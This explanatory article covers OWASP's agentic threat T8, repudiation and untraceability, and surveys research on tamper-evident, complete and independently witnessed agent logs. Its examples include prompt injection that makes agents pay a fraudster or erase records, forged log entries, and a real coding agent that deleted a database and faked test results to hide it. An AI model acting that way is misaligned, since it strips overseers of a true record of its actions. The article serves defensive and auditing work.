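# Repudiation and untraceability of agent actions (threat T8 in OWASP's agentic AI list)

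## What the OWASP entry says

Repudiation and untraceability is T8 in a list of security threats to AI agents maintained by OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance. The entry covers agent actions that nobody can later reconstruct or attribute to anyone because the records are missing, incomplete or altered. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, a group of practitioners from companies such as SAP, Intuit and Zenity, first published the list in February 2025 with 15 threats. Version 1.1, OWASP's *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* (2025), came out that December with 17. The two additions concern the protocols agents use to exchange messages (T16) and compromised components (T17). T8 kept its number in the revision, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario call minor in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

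Here, an agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out with tools such as email, databases or payments. Suppose an employee of a small firm asks an agent to pay the week's supplier invoices. The harness, which is the software that runs the agent, passes the model's requests to the mailbox, the accounts database and the bank, and logs each one. One email contains hidden text with new bank details for a supplier, and the agent sends 9,000 euros to that account. The log entry for this payment contains the time, the name of the payment tool and the word "success". The bank's records attribute the payment to a service account that all the firm's agents share.

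If the employee now denies having asked for that payment, nobody can prove otherwise. Repudiation means denying an action when nobody can prove who took it. Untraceability is the wider problem. Even if everyone at the firm is honest, they may be unable to work out which email led to which step, in what order, and on whose authority the money left.

Repudiation is the R in STRIDE, a method of threat modelling (working through a design to find what could go wrong with it) that Microsoft engineers devised in 1999. The other letters stand for spoofing, tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A textbook example of repudiation is a customer who denies having placed an order. When an agent acts, the person who gave the task, the team that configured the harness, the company that trained the model and whoever wrote the email could also deny responsibility.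 OWASP mentions STRIDE only in passing, as an established method with roots in traditional software flaws, and follows no single method itself.

### The definition and the examples

In its summary table, OWASP defines T8 as the case in which agents' actions "cannot be traced back or accounted for" because of too little logging and too little transparency in how the agent decides. According to a longer description, auditors then cannot check decisions, managers cannot say who is accountable, and malicious activity goes unnoticed. OWASP expects the worst effects in finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. It attributes the problem both to careless record-keeping and to the structure of agents, which may pursue several lines of reasoning and action in parallel.

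Logging and transparency are different requirements, but OWASP treats them as one. A complete log of tool calls shows what the agent in the example did, but not why the model mistook the hidden text for a genuine instruction. T8 contains no guidance on how much of the model's reasoning a record should include.

Three short scenarios follow the description:

- An attacker exploits weaknesses in the logging of an AI-driven financial system, so that unauthorized transactions leave an incomplete record or none, and the fraud becomes untraceable.
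- An attacker crafts interactions that make a security agent act while leaving minimal or obscure log entries. Investigators can then neither reconstruct the events nor identify the unauthorized access.
- A firm in a regulated industry runs an AI whose logging fails systematically. Its audit trails have holes, and nobody can verify whether its decisions complied with the rules.

T8 also appears in the three example deployments at the end of the document. One is an office copilot, an assistant with access to a user's mail, files and calendar. An attacker sends an email containing instructions that the copilot follows, a technique called indirect prompt injection. Without a log of the copilot's actions, the firm cannot detect the compromise or investigate it later. Another is a home security system whose agents watch the cameras. An attacker erases the logs of unauthorized access, and the break-in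 goes undetected. The last is a workflow that processes employees' expense claims. An attacker uses prompt injection to make its logging agent remove the fraudulent transactions from the record.

Across these six cases, T8 combines two largely unrelated problems, records that were never made and records that an attacker tampered with. In the copilot case and at the regulated firm, the records never existed because somebody built or configured the system badly. The security agent case also has missing records, but there an attacker causes the gap on purpose. In the camera and expense cases, the records existed and an attacker tampered with them. The financial scenario could fit either group, because OWASP has the attacker "manipulating records" so that transactions are omitted, which could mean deleting entries or preventing them. The two problems need different defences, since a team that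 has never logged payments needs to start logging them, while a team whose logs an intruder can edit needs to put them out of the intruder's reach.

All six cases are hypothetical and name no firm, date or loss. OWASP uses real incidents elsewhere in the same document. Under supply chain attacks, it describes the destructive prompt that an attacker inserted into Amazon's Q coding agent, and the Replit coding agent that deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure. The Replit case would have illustrated T8 fairly well, since false test results are a false record of what happened. The entry gives good reason to think that such failures can occur, but no evidence of how often they occur or how much damage they do.

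### What OWASP recommends, and what it leaves open

The summary table recommends comprehensive logging, cryptographic verification, enriched metadata and real-time monitoring. It also recommends cryptographically signed, immutable logs for regulatory compliance. A cryptographic signature lets a reader check who signed an entry and whether anyone has changed it since.

More detail comes in what OWASP calls playbooks, lists of measures that each cover several threats. T8 shares Playbook 1 with the manipulation of an agent's goals and with deceptive behaviour by agents, and step 3 of that playbook deals with traceability. It contains five measures:

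1. Keep cryptographic logs and immutable audit trails, to prevent tampering.
2. Run real-time anomaly detection on the agent's decision-making.
3. Monitor and log the occasions on which people override the AI's recommendations, and analyse reviewers' patterns for bias or for misalignment in the AI.
4. Flag reversals in high-risk workflows, where a reviewer first denies an output and someone later approves it under suspicious conditions.
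5. Flag responses that show attempts at manipulation or that influence human decisions in unintended ways.

Only the cryptographic logs and the log of overrides create records. Anomaly detection and the two kinds of flag are ways of reading records, so they depend on good ones already existing. This is probably because the playbook groups T8 with other threats under a title about preventing the manipulation of an agent's reasoning. Detecting manipulative responses clearly serves that aim more than traceability.

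The entry leaves out important details that a team would need to implement it. OWASP does not specify which fields a log entry should contain. "Enriched metadata" could mean the user's name, the model version, the full prompt, the permission under which a tool ran, or all of these, and in the invoice example that choice alone determines whether the log is useful. OWASP also leaves open who should write the log. "AI-generated logs" could mean logs that the model composes, logs that the harness writes about the model, or logs from a logging agent like the one the attacker manipulates in OWASP's expense example. Signing the logs would not have helped in that example if the same agent held the key.

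T8 does not describe how to test an agent's logs. A team could reasonably want a procedure such as running the agent through a known task, giving the log to someone who was not present, and checking whether that person can reconstruct what happened. Without a test and a passing threshold, two firms could both report full compliance while one logs a tenth of what the other does. However, OWASP presents the document as a reference for identifying threats, the first of a series, and the other sixteen entries are about as brief.

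### T8 in OWASP's later work

OWASP published the December 2025 revision alongside a shorter and more prominent list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. More than 100 experts helped write the Top 10, which OWASP (2025) offers as a starting point for builders and decision-makers. Its ten headings do not include repudiation or untraceability. They are goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents.

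The Top 10 now treats traceability as a defence against other risks. For rogue agents, it recommends comprehensive, signed and immutable audit logs of actions, tool calls and messages between agents. It also calls for "strong observability", which HUMAN Security, a vendor whose blog explains the list to website owners, describes as seeing what agents do, why they do it, and which tools and identities they use. In the "detect" row of a table of mitigations in *Agentic Security*, the initiative's co-lead, Sotiropoulos (2026), tells defenders to log everything with provenance (a note of where each item came from) and never to run an agent without telemetry.

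By contrast, OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) includes Agent Untraceability among its ten core risks. It is ninth in both the 2025 edition and version 0.8, released on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). OWASP describes the risk more fully there than in T8. Investigators must be able to establish identities, authorizations and the sequence of events. This is hard because an agent borrows the permissions of whoever triggers it, so a single operation may appear under several identities in several systems' logs. AIVSS also covers the injection of false log entries to mislead an investigation, which T8 omits.

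The score itself starts from CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 severity rating for software flaws, and moves it some way towards 10 according to how agent-like the system is:

score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

B is the CVSS base score. F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and opacity, each of which an assessor sets at 0, 0.5 or 1. T reflects how mature the known exploits are, and M reduces the result where defences are in place. For untraceability, OWASP scores an example in which a development flaw leaves logs missing or wrong across many parallel copies of an agent. The base score is only 5.3, because the system keeps running and no data leaks. With F at 6.5, T at the default of 0.97 and M at 1 for no mitigation, the agent factors add (10 − 5.3) × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 3.0, for a total of 8.3, in the "High" band. That is the second-lowest of the ten scores, though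 only two other risks gain more from the agent factors. The decimals should carry little weight, because someone chose each factor in half-point steps for one invented scenario.

AIVSS also includes a table matching its risks to the Top 10. The table lists untraceability twice, under identity and privilege abuse and under rogue agents, both times as a secondary match.

The idea behind T8 may have come from "Agent Untraceability", an entry in a list of agent risks hosted by Precize, a security vendor. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the list's repository to November 2024, three months before OWASP's list. OWASP acknowledges Precize among its sources in general terms, and Ken Huang, who edited Precize's list, is a core contributor to OWASP's. But OWASP does not credit Precize for T8 specifically, and the repository's age does not show when the entry was added, so the link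 is plausible but unproven. Precize's list is much more clearly related to AIVSS, because four of AIVSS's ten headings match Precize's word for word, including "Agent Untraceability".

### A threat, or a missing control?

The different treatment of T8 in the Top 10 and in AIVSS reflects a disagreement about what kind of thing T8 is. It can be read as the absence of a safeguard. OWASP's own definition supports this reading, since "insufficient logging" describes something a defender failed to do. A missing log does not by itself cause a theft, and in the copilot example the prompt injection causes all the damage. The camera deployment example includes almost the same event under two threats. Under tool misuse an attacker tricks the AI into clearing the intrusion logs, and under T8 an attacker erases them. When the AIVSS project surveyed its contributors in December 2025, untraceability ranked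 low. OWASP attributes this to its being a "compounding or downstream" risk, whose severity shows only after something else has failed. OWASP adds that the ranking does not mean a low impact in absolute terms, and the average scores of all ten risks were close together.

The regulated firm is the best counterexample. Nobody attacks it, and every decision its AI made may have been lawful, but it faces legal risk simply because it cannot show that. Lost records are also a more serious problem with agents than with ordinary software. Engineers can often recover a conventional program's behaviour by running it again on the same input, but an agent given the same prompt may take a different path, as OWASP notes in AIVSS. The original record may therefore be the only evidence of what the agent did. Trying to destroy that evidence is an attack by any normal definition, which is why STRIDE lists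 both tampering and repudiation as threats.

Separating the two causes resolves much of the dispute. An intruder who alters records is carrying out an attack, so it is reasonable to count that as a threat. If the records were never made, a control is missing, which can do harm even without an attacker. OWASP's most specific recommendation, signed and immutable logs, addresses altered records but does not help when a payment was never logged.

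## The case for complete, signed logs

The strongest version of OWASP's remedy requires a log to contain enough to reconstruct and judge each action, which OWASP calls "comprehensive" logging. It also requires that any later change to the log be detectable.

### What a complete log contains

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed definition of an auditable system. It starts from the verdict an auditor must reach after something goes wrong and works back to the evidence needed. The auditor must establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Each question corresponds to one property of the record, and a system is auditable when its record has all five.

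Action recoverability means that the record covers every action a policy might concern, in enough detail to reconstruct it. A log can cover every action and still lack the necessary detail. In the invoice example, the log had an entry for the 9,000-euro payment, but the entry recorded only the tool and the outcome. If reconstructing a payment takes five fields (the tool, the amount, the account, the invoice and the outcome), that entry gives 100% coverage but 40% fidelity.

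Lifecycle coverage concerns what happened around an action, such as retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, fails a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell this run from one in which nothing went wrong.

Responsibility attribution requires a record of the whole chain, from the tool that acted back to the person who gave the task. Evidence integrity means protection against later edits. One scale grades it from 0 (no protection) through append-only and hash-chained logs to 3 (signed logs).

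The remaining property, policy checkability, means that the record can be checked mechanically to see whether the agent followed a rule. The answer can be "comply", "violate" or undecidable (⊥). It is undecidable if even one field needed to decide the rule is missing from every recorded step that bears on it. For example, suppose a rule requires someone other than the requester to approve each payment. If the log has no field for the approver, the rule is undecidable no matter how many payments are logged.

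Nian and colleagues say this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from their definition, under which a rule is decidable only if every required field is present. The definition is arguably a little too strict, because if the rule applied only above 5,000 euros, an auditor could clear a payment of 450 euros without knowing who approved it. Even so, a team should list the rules it may later have to prove it followed and derive the log's fields from them before deployment, because no later analysis can restore a field that nobody recorded. This works for rules that a machine can check, but not for a rule like "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer", which needs judgement.

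A sensible baseline log for an agent should include its inputs, each tool call with its parameters, the output, the eventual outcome, and a trace of the model's reasoning. The trace would include how the agent divided the goal into steps, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. It is weaker evidence than the tool calls because a model's stated reasoning does not always match what produced its behaviour.

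The five properties provide much of the test that T8 lacks, because a team can count the actions, fields and phases that reached the log. But Nian and colleagues leave the passing thresholds to each deployment and acknowledge that they have no empirical guidance on setting them.

### A formal definition of nonrepudiation

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, are mainly concerned with researchers who fabricate results, but they extend their argument to agents. Their definition begins with a designation D, a rule that selects which actions somebody must account for, such as tool calls, file writes and messages. A system provides agent nonrepudiation with respect to D if, for every executed action xₖ with D(xₖ) = 1, the record contains an entry eₖ that binds together:

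- the identity αₖ of the agent that acted;
- the content (ιₖ, ωₖ), meaning the inputs and outputs observed at the time;
- the position of the action in the order of the session.

After the session, it must be impossible for any party to deny or alter any of these without a verifier rejecting the record and locating the altered entry. This is much more demanding than ordinary logging because it applies even to the agent and its operator.

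The definition also requires completeness "by construction", meaning that no action can take effect until its entry is in the log. Telling an agent to log its own actions does not meet this requirement, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip the entry. Keita and Homan instead put a recording hook where the agent calls its tools. An entry written before a payment cannot contain the bank's reply, so a working system presumably needs one entry for the request and another for the result.

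The guarantee covers only what D covers. If D includes payments but not edits to the list of suppliers, an attacker can change a supplier's bank details without leaving a log entry. Keita and Homan's tool, K-Veritas, applies the definition to agent sessions, but they report no test of it against an attacker. They also acknowledge that software of this kind cannot stop someone who controls the operating system's kernel. The definition is probably best treated as a target that real systems approach.

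### Three payments in a hash chain

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. With SHA-256, the usual choice, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. The simple design in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS".

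SHA-256 fingerprints are usually written as 64 characters, so this example uses a toy version that can be checked by hand. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the amount and the account number, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 euros to account 314 | 7 × 0 + 1,200 + 314 = 1,514 | 514 |
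| 2 | 9,000 euros to account 527 | 7 × 514 + 9,000 + 527 = 13,125 | 125 |
| 3 | 450 euros to account 268 | 7 × 125 + 450 + 268 = 1,593 | 593 |

Account 527 belongs to the fraudster. To hide this, someone edits entry 2 to show the money going to the supplier's real account, 641. A verifier repeats the calculation and gets 7 × 514 + 9,000 + 641 = 13,239, so the fingerprint should be 239. The log has 125, so verification fails at entry 2.

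The forger can replace 125 with 239 so that entry 2 passes. Verification then fails at entry 3, which depends on entry 2, because 7 × 239 + 450 + 268 = 2,391 gives 391 and the log has 593.

So the forger replaces 593 as well. No entry follows it, so the log, now with fingerprints 514, 239 and 391, passes every check. A longer chain would not help much, since a computer can recalculate millions of entries in seconds. A hash chain on its own can reveal that someone edited one entry and left the rest alone, but not that someone rewrote the whole file.

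A checkpoint makes this kind of rewriting detectable. Suppose the firm sent the number 593 to its outside accountant after the third payment. The rewritten log ends in 391, so the accountant can tell that it differs from the log that existed then. Deleting entry 3 would also leave a valid chain, but it would end in 125, and the same comparison would reveal the deletion.

To avoid detection, the forger would need a false log that still ends in 593. This is easy with the toy function. If the forger changes the amount to 8,886 along with the account, entry 2's value is 125 again and all later values match. With SHA-256, finding such a substitute is infeasible, which is why real systems use it.

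### Signatures, and who holds the key

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. If the harness signs every fingerprint, an intruder who can edit the log file but has no access to the private key cannot sign 239 and 391, so the rewrite fails even without a checkpoint.

The firm, however, does have the key, so it can rewrite the chain and sign every entry again. Signatures made with the operator's key therefore protect the operator against intruders, but do little for a bank or regulator that distrusts the operator. Nian and colleagues put signed logs at the top of their scale because third parties can verify them without relying on the original system. That seems too generous when the original system holds the key. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) is more careful, and warns that an append-only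 log run within the operator's own trust domain still requires trust in the operator. In K-Veritas, a separate service holds the key and receives only fingerprints.

The distinction is older than AI agents. Schneier and Kelsey designed logs for a machine that an attacker might take over, so that the attacker could not change entries written before the takeover without being detected. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, went further and treated the logger as untrusted. In their design, auditors challenge the logger to prove that particular events are still in the log and that the log is consistent with what they saw earlier. The accountant who keeps the number 593 does a very simple version of this check.

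How often a firm should make checkpoints depends on how much history it is willing to leave exposed. With one checkpoint a day, an operator could rewrite everything logged since the last one. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests a checkpoint after every privileged action in high-risk settings and one per mission in a low-risk simulator. For payments, a checkpoint after every privileged action seems reasonable, since each is only a few dozen bytes.

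*Mandato* (2026), a system for enforcing signed permissions on agents, adds trusted timestamps to its checkpoints. According to its description, an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but completeness here can only mean that no entry has disappeared since the last checkpoint. As *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out, an action that nobody logged changes neither the chain nor the checkpoint.

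Complete logs also create a privacy problem, because the fields needed to reconstruct a payment are often personal data. *Mandato* can store a hash of a sensitive value instead of the value itself, so that the firm can reveal the original later and prove it is unchanged. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system that runs on a separate machine from the agent, encrypts the sensitive content and erases it after a set period. The hash chain can still be verified after the erasure, because it was computed from hashes of the content. But if a rule depends on the erased content, no one can determine from the log whether that rule was followed, so a firm has to consider its rules when it sets the retention period.

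### Whether it is practical

The main evidence that such logging is practical comes from *AEGIS*, in which Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) built and tested a layer that sits between an agent and its tools. The layer, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before execution, extracts the text from the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks and applies the firm's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. Aegis signs a record of each decision and adds it to a SHA-256 chain.

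Nian and colleagues report that Aegis supports 14 agent frameworks and blocked all 48 attacks in a curated test set. It also wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition that resembled an attack. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were under 23.1 milliseconds. Users would not notice this delay, because a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

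The delay is the most relevant of these figures, but Yuan and colleagues measured it on a local deployment, without the network distance a real one might have. They list its components as text extraction, a round trip to the gateway, classification and policy evaluation, and do not mention writing the signed record. Other groups' results suggest that hash-chaining, at least, adds almost no delay. *Governed MCP* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls inside an operating system's kernel, reports 0.73 microseconds per hash-chained audit record. Microsoft also describes a control layer that keeps a hash-chained log of every tool call, with policy checks that take less than a millisecond.

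The attack result is less informative about logging. Yuan and colleagues chose the 48 attacks from known techniques, and even if the attacks had been a random sample of real ones, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. More importantly, nobody tested whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident from the resulting logs.

Aegis also attributes responsibility incompletely. It records the immediate executor and the session, but only part of the chain above them. If a planning agent had passed the invoices to a payment agent, the log would reliably identify the payment agent but might not show who had asked the planner. Aegis does not record calls that bypass its software.

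The basic format shows signs of becoming standard. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) reports that a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, defines an agent audit format with SHA-256 chaining and optional signatures.

### What can be recovered without logs

Complete logs would matter less if investigators could reconstruct events from whatever an agent left behind. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested one way of doing this. Each agent in a group uses its own secret key to slightly bias its word choices. An auditor who holds the keys can then estimate which agent wrote which passage, even when the text no longer includes any names.

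The hidden-signal method was tested on transcripts of failed tasks. A model was asked to name the agent responsible for each failure, using three different search procedures. When the agents' names were removed, accuracy was 21.5% to 24.5% with the hidden signal and 0% to 4.2% without it. On intact transcripts, the same procedures reached 33% to 54%.

This is a real improvement over having nothing, but it still means naming the wrong agent more than three times in four. The method also requires every agent to embed its signal as it writes, and a firm organized enough to arrange that could probably have kept a log. Recovery is a fallback for text that has been copied out of the system that produced it. Because the signal is in text, it could help to show which agent drafted a message, but it cannot establish that a payment took place, whether the payment complied with a rule, or whether someone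 altered the records.

### How bad current practice is

Nian and colleagues argue that most agents fall well short of their standard. Their main figure is 617 security findings in six prominent open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes the scanner that produced this figure. The scanner searches code and configuration files for unsafe tool inputs, exposed credentials and excessive privileges. About 64% of the findings concern tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

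None of these findings measures logging directly. A tool that runs any command the model sends it is dangerous, but it could still keep a perfect record of those commands. Nian and colleagues treat the findings as proxy evidence, arguing that projects which miss basic security are unlikely to meet the stricter requirements of an audit. This is plausible, because an attacker who takes over an agent may also reach its logs, but the findings are only weak evidence about logging.

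The raw count also needs caution, because such totals can far exceed the number of real defects. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and then classified 615 of them (90.4%) as likely false positives. Most of those reflected OpenClaw's deliberately permissive plugin design, so the rate may not carry over to the six projects.

Their survey of published work is more relevant. Only two of the approaches they reviewed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. But the survey covers research papers, so it provides little evidence about what companies run. Nian and colleagues did not attempt a direct measurement, which would involve sampling deployed agents and counting how many of their actions were logged with the necessary fields. They acknowledge that the scanner, Aegis and the recovery method are all their own tools,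 and that they have not fully audited any single system.

### Is blocking more important?

Some argue that a firm that can afford only one safeguard should buy the one that stops a bad payment, because a log cannot recover the 9,000 euros. Yuan and colleagues make this case in presenting Aegis. In their example, an agent sends a database a command to delete its table of audit logs after a prompt injection. A monitoring tool could record the attempt, but only after the agent had made it.

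Nian and colleagues reply that even with blocking, someone has to explain why a call was blocked, trace the calls that went through, and establish who overrode a refusal. The need to trace calls that went through is the most persuasive of these reasons, because a filter stops only what its rules cover. The fraudulent invoice payment used the correct tool, a normal amount and a valid account number, so none of Aegis's 22 patterns would obviously match it. Unless the firm had a policy about new bank details, the payment would have gone ahead. Stored records also let people find what they missed the first time. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered an incident from that January, involving an early version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, in saved transcripts that its first scan had overlooked.

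In most designs the two safeguards barely compete for resources, since the component that decides whether to allow a call is also well placed to record it. They do conflict when the log is unavailable. If the log must be complete by construction, the agent has to stop, because no payment may leave without an entry. A firm paying invoices can probably tolerate an hour's delay. But if an agent is isolating infected computers during a cyberattack, stopping could do more damage than a gap in the record, and its operator might reasonably let it continue and accept that some of its actions will be untraceable.

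## The case for a record the agent's software does not write

Even if no payment can go out before its log entry exists, the log's reliability still depends on the code that writes the entry. In most agents, that code is part of the harness. Some researchers conclude that nobody outside the firm can check such a log, however well the firm seals it with hash chains and signatures. They want an independent record, written by a component that neither the harness nor the team running it controls. In the invoice example, the bank's own list of transfers is such a record.

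In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the courtroom term for a record that only its writer backs. They argue that a harness's account of its own conduct, like a party's in court, does not prove that conduct.

### Two histories with the same log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives the logical argument. Suppose the firm claims that every payment its agent made last month had permission. In one possible history, the agent made payments a and b, both with permission. In another, it also made payment c without permission, and the harness left c out of the log.

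| | Payments made | Payments in the log | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | a, b | a, b | Yes |
| History 2 | a, b, c | a, b | No |

An auditor who reads only the log sees the same entries in both histories and must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in history 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1, so a sound rule, meaning one that never gives either verdict wrongly, can only answer "undecidable". No sound rule that reads only the harness's log can ever confirm the claim, because for every history in which the firm complied, there is another with the same log and one more payment that the harness omitted.

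Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints do not help, because payment c has no entry for them to protect. The log has integrity, since nobody changed its entries, but it may be incomplete. Financial auditors test completeness separately, by starting from outside sources, such as confirmations from third parties, and looking for the matching entries in the company's books.

The proof assumes that the agent and its team may omit an action but never log one that did not happen. It also assumes that an independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the team cannot alter those records. Real harnesses can also log actions that never happened, which makes their logs even less reliable than the proof assumes.

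The soundness requirement matters more. A sound rule must never be wrong, but real auditors work from samples and accept some risk of error. A signed log from a careful firm can be reasonable evidence, though not proof, that the firm complied. History 2 could also be ruled out without an independent record if an outsider could verify that no payment can bypass the recording hook, as Keita and Homan's definition requires.

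Refuting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the bank's records show payment c, and a complete list of permissions kept by someone else contains none that covers it, the claim is false no matter what other records are missing. The list has to be complete because otherwise the record of the permission might have been lost. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that would reveal any violating payment, which a firm with patchy records can't provide.

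### What harnesses leave out

Dai and colleagues looked for independent records in 16 open-source agent frameworks, most of them for programming. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. A language model made these judgements, quoting a file and line for each, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16. Human annotators rechecked other parts of the audit but not this one. The sample excludes closed-source products such as Claude Code, which may do better or worse.

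The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, one of these frameworks, and made it write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a sentence the model never produced, stating that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. Aider computed the chain over whatever it wrote, so this outcome was certain in advance and illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

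The results for SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, are more informative because nobody tampered with its software. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it doesn't accept. In 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SWE-agent's records were missing some tool calls. Across all 28 runs, 37 of 412 calls (9%) were missing, with no indication of this in the records.

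However, SWE-agent had refused at least 35 of those 37 calls, so almost all the missing entries were attempts, not completed actions. In the invoice example, an investigator would miss an attempt to pay the fraudster but not an actual payment. The problem was also concentrated in SWE-agent, which produced 31 of the 33 misleading records that Dai and colleagues found among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses.

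### Can a careful reader tell?

A second record might be unnecessary if false records looked suspicious to an experienced reader. To test whether they do, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on 14 programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated real production failures, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice using Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs.

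The researchers then copied 115 of the records and altered each copy once, by removing an entry, rewriting one or adding a false one. Readers received one record at a time and had to decide whether someone had altered it.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

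Claude performed best overall, since Gemini achieved its high detection rate by flagging two in five clean records. But even Claude would be of little use if forgery were rare. If 100 of 10,000 records were altered, it would flag about 49 of the altered records and 495 clean ones, so only 9% of its flags would be correct.

The human figures come from twenty volunteers, not professional auditors, with three judging each copy. Dai and colleagues also repaired their script five times, until a model comparing both copies side by side could no longer reliably pick the altered one, so cruder forgeries would probably be easier to spot.

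Omissions were especially hard to detect, as expected from the two-histories argument. Claude said that 7 of the 14 aider records with a missing reply were unfaithful, but it said the same of 5 of 13 faithful records. It flagged the invented sentence about passing tests in all 14 records when asked whether the record was faithful, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report every time.

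### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

Every harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues recorded what happened at both points. A proxy relayed traffic between the harness and the model and logged every request and reply. Their system also logged every program started and every file changed in the environment. These entries form a ledger that the harness cannot edit.

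A program then divides the harness's record into units, each a piece of model text, the arguments of a tool call, or a tool's output, and compares them with the ledger. Anything in the ledger that is missing from the record is an omission, and a unit with no match in the ledger is an invention or a rewrite. If the model asked to pay account 527 but the harness logged account 641, the program would report the logged request because it has no match in the ledger.

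This comparison has to be mechanical. When Dai and colleagues simply gave the ledger to the model readers along with the record, the readers became no better at naming the fault in a run.

The strictest test used rules fixed before three of the harnesses were run with GPT-5.5. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of the clean records, but SWE-agent really had omitted them. Every clean record failed when compared with the ledger of a different task, so the absence of false alarms was not due to loose rules. Still, zero false alarms in 84 records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, which would matter to a firm checking thousands of runs a day.

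In an earlier test on records from runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations. Its false-alarm rate depends on a list of exemptions, which each format needs for text that the harness legitimately writes itself. The researchers wrote part of that list after reading these records. The comparison flagged 37 of 115 clean records when it used only the exemptions they had named beforehand, and one when it used the full list. Most of the 37 were flagged for a harmless reason: the harness never sent the final tool output back to the model. A firm connecting a new harness will probably see a rate closer to the higher figure at first.

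The method also held up fairly well against deliberate evasion. A model that knew all the rules made 100 attempts to insert a false entry. The comparison caught all 65 that used new text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers changed one line of a stricter version, which then caught all 50 in the second round. But the stricter version also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

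A harness can also give the model false results. Dai and colleagues built one that changed a failed test into a pass before either the model or the record received the result, so the proxy's entries were false too. But the environment side had logged the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. This exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 control runs.

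The exit code does not show what a program printed, so a change to a run's final output can go undetected. The comparison also does not check the prompts that a harness writes. More importantly for T8, every task was a programming job of at most seven minutes, so the experiment does not show how well such a ledger would cover payments or emails.

In these experiments the operator ran the ledger and could have rewritten it, so it has the same weakness as a log signed with the firm's own key. The model provider's stored copies of model calls partly solve this. In the GPT-5.5 test, the provider's copies matched the ledger exactly for all 708 calls. But for two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of calls. Such copies also never cover what happened outside the model.

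### Other sources of an independent record

*HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate witness programs at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and task delegation. Each witness numbers its entries in sequence, so an auditor who sees entry 43 directly after entry 41 knows that 42 is missing. An action that avoids all five points leaves no gap in the numbering.

In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the services that an agent contacts write the record. Each service signs a receipt for what it observed, encrypts it for the agent's owner and adds it to a public log. For the 9,000 euros, the bank would sign a receipt that neither the harness nor the firm could forge. For payments, this is better evidence than a log of model traffic because it comes from the party that moved the money. However, the design depends on each service taking part, and an outside auditor would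 presumably need the owner's help to decrypt the receipts.

### The Copilot audit-log fault

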